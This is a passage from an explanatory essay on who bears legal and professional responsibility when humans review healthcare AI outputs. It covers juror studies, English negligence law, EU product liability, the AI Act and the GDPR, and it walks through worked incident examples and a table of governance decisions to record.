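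In one example, a doctor examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and sees what looks like a harmless cyst, but the AI marks it as highly suspicious. If the doctor accepts the AI's assessment, the patient may have an unnecessary and possibly harmful procedure. If the doctor overrules it, they have to document their reasons, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy. They may also be liable for a late diagnosis if the AI turns out to be right.

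In this example, the doctor did the examination themselves, so they have independent grounds for a decision and may well know enough to overrule the AI. But disagreeing with the AI takes more work and carries more legal risk than agreeing, which distorts the decision. More training wouldn't solve this, but the hospital could help by requiring the same documentation for either choice. The argument about lack of knowledge fits better where the reviewer sees only the AI's output.

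Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* also argues that manufacturers use clinicians to pass risk on to the users of their products, but it proposes a different remedy. Manufacturers with enough evidence would state that clinicians can "rely" on an output instead of having to review it, and making that claim would put responsibility on the manufacturer. One example is a product that reports normal chest X-rays by itself while people regularly audit a sample. Hardian Health advises device makers, and its clients include the company behind that product, but the proposal would require such companies to have more evidence than they need now.

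Some people want to take the doctor out of the loop. According to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, Vinod Khosla, Neal Khosla and Ezekiel Emanuel argue in a JAMA article that keeping people in the loop may worsen results, because an AI alone could outperform doctors who use it. Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist and Neal Khosla runs a health technology company. If they are right about a particular task, a nominal reviewer gives the patient only somebody to blame. But removing the reviewer leaves open who will explain a mistake to the patient and who will pay for it.

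*Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint in The Lancet, points out that some harms fall mainly on particular groups of patients, and that a single reviewer may not see these harms even with more time. If an AI misses 5% of cancers in one group and 10% in another, no single error looks unusual in a patient's record, so only someone who compares the groups can find the difference. The viewpoint concludes that current oversight makes individuals responsible and obscures the role of institutions.

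### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

The doctor with the thyroid patient has some reason to worry about overruling the AI. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had followed or rejected an AI's advice and whose patient had then come to harm. The AI had recommended either standard or unusual treatment. Following a recommendation of standard treatment reduced the doctor's liability in participants' eyes. Doctors who rejected a recommendation of unusual treatment and gave standard treatment instead got no similar protection.

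Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) reported a similar experiment in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. Participants read about a patient who was suing a radiologist for missing a brain bleed. About 50% sided with the patient if the AI had also missed the bleed, and about 73% if the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. For a missed lung cancer, the figures were about 64% and 79%. Participants who learned how often the AI was wrong were more lenient toward the radiologist, at least in the brain bleed case.

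These results give doctors a reason to agree with an AI even when it is probably wrong. In an invented example, an AI marks 100 thyroid nodules as suspicious and 90 of them are harmless. A doctor who overrules the AI on all 90 spares those patients a biopsy. If the same doctor also overrules it on one of the ten cancers, a jury will hear only about that case. The doctor was right 99 times out of 100, but the participants' reactions suggest that the jury would focus on the AI's warning.

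The experiments have limits. The participants read short descriptions and didn't hear witnesses or discuss the case with each other. Many claims end in a settlement, and in England a judge normally decides medical negligence cases without a jury. Reviewers may still act on what they expect a court to do.

### Negligence and employers

Medical liability usually depends on fault. The patient has to show that a professional fell below the accepted standard of care and that this caused harm. Giorgetti and colleagues note that courts generally ask experts what the standard was. For AI review, the experts may have little established practice to refer to.

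The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice backs, has published its view of how English law would handle harm from AI. According to Mondaq's *AI Liability*, the taskforce expects contracts to settle most liability questions between the companies that build, sell and use AI. Negligence would be the main framework where no contract covers the harm. Professionals could be negligent in how they use AI and sometimes in failing to use it, so a hospital can't be sure of avoiding liability by not using it.

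An AI is not a legal person, so it can't be liable, and nobody is liable for it in the way an employer is liable for its staff. But the Society for Computers & Law's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* explains that an employer can be liable for an employee who uses AI negligently. The patient can therefore often claim from the hospital instead of the reviewer. The hospital may also be negligent in its own right, for example if it sets a workload that makes careful review impossible.

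The test for causation can also place responsibility on the hospital. In English law, a patient generally has to show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. The clerk with one minute had about a 27% chance of catching the surname even with careful use of that minute, so better effort probably wouldn't have prevented the disclosure. With the full three minutes, the chance would have been 80%. On these figures, a claim about the hospital's time limit could succeed, but a claim about the clerk's effort would fail. Courts consider the facts of the particular error as well as averages, so a claim about the clerk's effort might succeed if the surname was in the first line.

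### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, usually called the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they weren't careless. It counts software as a product and applies to products that first go on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring them under the new ones. Each member state must put the directive into national law, and by June 2026 only Hungary had done so.

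The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the manufacturer disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product is defective. The court must also presume that the product is defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

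Under one article, a manufacturer's liability to the injured person isn't reduced when someone else's act or omission also contributed to the damage. So if a defective AI misreads a scan and a radiologist approves the result, the manufacturer can't pay the patient less because of the radiologist's mistake. A contract can't limit what the manufacturer owes the patient either. National law may still let the manufacturer recover part of the money from the hospital.

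The manufacturer could still argue that the product wasn't defective, because its instructions required a doctor to check every result. That argument may fail, because the court also has to consider how people could foreseeably use the product. A company that sells its AI as a way to double the number of scans a radiologist reads can foresee that the checks will be quick.

A hospital can also become a manufacturer under the directive if it develops a product for its own use. The same could happen if it substantially modifies an AI outside the original maker's control, perhaps by retraining it. A public hospital might avoid liability by showing that it didn't use the product in the course of a commercial activity.

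The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data that aren't used professionally. It doesn't cover a distorted statistic, and it covers a leaked medical history only if the leak causes one of these kinds of damage, such as a depressive illness.

National law still governs claims that a hospital or doctor was careless. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, which would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume causation. It withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it thought governments were unlikely to agree, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The EU has therefore made it easier for patients to sue the makers of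 AI, but not the organisations that use it.

Great Britain has kept its older product liability law, which usually covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, has proposed extending the law to software and AI. The proposal would cover destroyed or corrupted data, but not data leaks. The consultation runs until January 2027.

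### Duties that a signature doesn't transfer

Several rules give duties to organisations, which remain accountable however many employees sign off. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, for example, covers deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk AI system. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, give the people who oversee the system the support they need, and make sure any input data they control are suitable. They must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they find a serious risk, they must stop using the system and report the problem. Breaking these rules can lead to a fine, which for a large company can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

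Like the Act's other rules for high-risk systems, these duties don't apply yet, and they wouldn't normally cover the three record tasks. They are still a sensible model because they require the deployer to provide capable reviewers, not just name someone as the reviewer.

The GDPR makes the data controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, responsible for keeping them secure. If data leak, the controller normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the leak puts people at high risk, the controller must also tell them. Anyone who suffers damage, including distress, from a breach of the GDPR can claim compensation. In the *juris* case (2024), the Court of Justice of the EU held that a controller can't escape liability merely by showing that an employee failed to follow instructions.

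The ICH guideline for clinical trials lets investigators delegate tasks to their staff and sponsors transfer tasks to other companies. Whoever delegates or transfers a task keeps ultimate responsibility for it and must supervise the work. An investigator therefore can't answer an inspector's question by saying that a coordinator approved the AI's entry.

### A missed cancer report

A cancer registry's AI scores a report of a rare mouth cancer just below the cut-off for human review, so no registrar sees it. At the end of the year, the registry's director signs off the published figures, which omit the case.

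No registrar could have prevented this error by working harder, but the managers could have, by setting a lower cut-off for rare cancers or paying for a larger sample of unflagged reports. If the developer knew that the AI often missed such cancers, it could have prevented the error by telling the registry. The director has to explain the error, but a registry that allows its language models to miss up to 2% of reportable reports, as British Columbia's does, has accepted some misses. The director should be able to show who chose the limit and why, and whether recent audits found the AI within it.

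Probably nobody is liable, because the patient's doctor has the original report and treatment doesn't depend on the registry. That could change if the registry used its flags to invite patients for follow-up care. A patient who missed an important appointment and became more seriously ill might then have a negligence claim against the registry, and perhaps one against the AI's manufacturer under the new directive.

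The registrar's position would also be different if the AI had flagged the report and the registrar had read and discarded it. They would have had the whole text and the authority to keep the report, so they would have to answer for the decision.

### A wrong adverse event on a trial form

An adverse event is any harmful medical event during a trial, whether or not the drug caused it. A nurse writes that a participant "felt dizzy on Monday, fainted on Wednesday, kept in hospital overnight". The AI enters "dizziness, mild", and the coordinator confirms it after 45 seconds. The night in hospital makes this a serious event, which EU law requires the investigator to report to the sponsor within 24 hours of learning about it. The investigator doesn't report it, and the participant receives the next dose as planned, faints again and breaks a hip.

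The coordinator could have prevented the second fall, because they had the note and it is short. If they saw only the first sentence, which the AI had highlighted, the company that designed the screen could also have prevented the fall. The hospital could have prevented it too, by having someone read every note for side effects before seeing the AI's list. The sponsor could have tested how often the AI missed serious events before allowing hospitals to use it.

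The investigator has to explain the hospital's data and the participant's care, and the sponsor has to explain how it supervised the trial. Regulators may question both, and could also doubt the rest of the trial's safety data.

The participant could have several routes to compensation. EU law requires trials to have arrangements, often insurance, to compensate participants for damage from taking part. The hospital may be liable for its staff's negligence. If the AI was defective and came under the new directive, its manufacturer may be liable for the full damage, even though the coordinator also made a mistake. If the participant hadn't fallen again, there would be no injury to compensate, but the investigator and the sponsor would still have to correct the record and explain the error.

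### A leaked name

A hospital sends a partner 1,000 redacted letters under contract, after one person has read each in full. A researcher recognises a neighbour's surname in a letter about a psychiatric admission.

The reviewer could have prevented the leak, although even a careful reader misses some names. The hospital had more control, because it could have kept the letters in a secure research environment or left out the psychiatric ones. In the earlier example, 40 identifiers were still visible in 1,000 letters after review, so a hospital that had done this calculation would have had reason to expect a leak.

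The hospital has to explain the leak, because it is the data controller. It should ask the partner to delete the letter and find out who has read it. It will probably have to inform the regulator within 72 hours, and the patient as well, since a psychiatric history is sensitive and somebody who knows the patient has seen it.

The hospital may also have to compensate the patient for distress. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that a leak doesn't in itself prove that security was inadequate, but the controller must prove that it was adequate. To do that, the hospital would need its test results for the AI, the reviewer's catch rate and its reasons for choosing this kind of release, because the reviewer's signature would prove only that somebody had looked at the letter.

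The AI company may be liable if it processed the letters for the hospital and broke its own duties under the GDPR. Otherwise, if the AI performed worse than the company had promised, the hospital may be able to recover some of the money from the company under their contract.

### What to settle and record beforehand

In each incident, the important decisions came before the error. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* therefore recommends assigning responsibility before anyone uses the AI. "The hospital is responsible" is too vague, because staff still wouldn't know whom to call when the error rate rises.

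| Decision | What to write down | Problem it avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Who does each task | Who checks outputs, sets the time per record, monitors errors and can stop the AI | Everyone assumes that someone else noticed the problem |
| What a signature means | The exact check, such as "I compared the dose with the doctor's note" | Staff sign for more than they had time to read |
| How many errors are acceptable | The limit, the reasons for it and who approved it | A reviewer takes the blame for a miss that managers had accepted |
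| What happens after a disagreement | That the employer will support a reviewer who followed the procedure, whether they accepted or overruled the AI | Reviewers agree with the AI to protect themselves |
| What the supplier must do | Disclose known weaknesses, announce updates, help to investigate errors and pay an agreed share of compensation | The hospital can't find out why the AI failed |
| Who explains an error | Who informs patients, sponsors and regulators, and by when | The hospital misses a legal deadline |

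Manufacturers often disclaim liability for errors, as *From Algorithm to Bedside* points out, so the supplier's duties need particular attention. The law firm Matheson's advice, *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), suggests establishing who can change each part of the software that affects safety, who reviews its performance and who decides on a remedy. A hospital could ask its supplier these questions before signing the contract.

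For each output, the system should record the AI's version, the source document, the AI's answer, any changes the reviewer made and the time they spent. Software can do most of this automatically. For highly critical outputs, the reviewer should also give a short reason, whether or not they agree with the AI. Pan and colleagues recommend designing the form to discourage stock phrases, since identical entries of "reviewed and agreed" are weak evidence of a careful review.

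The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which is too short for many disputes. Under the new Product Liability Directive, an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and the right to compensation normally lasts up to ten years. A hospital that deletes its logs after six months may be unable to show what the AI displayed or what the reviewer did. But logs about patients are personal data, so the hospital should keep only what it needs and restrict who can read it.

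Such records can count against the organisation as well as for it. Logs showing that reviewers had 18 seconds for each entry help the reviewer and harm the manager who set the pace, which may tempt managers not to record review times. A worried reviewer can keep a copy of any message in which they warned that the time was too short, as long as it contains no patient data.
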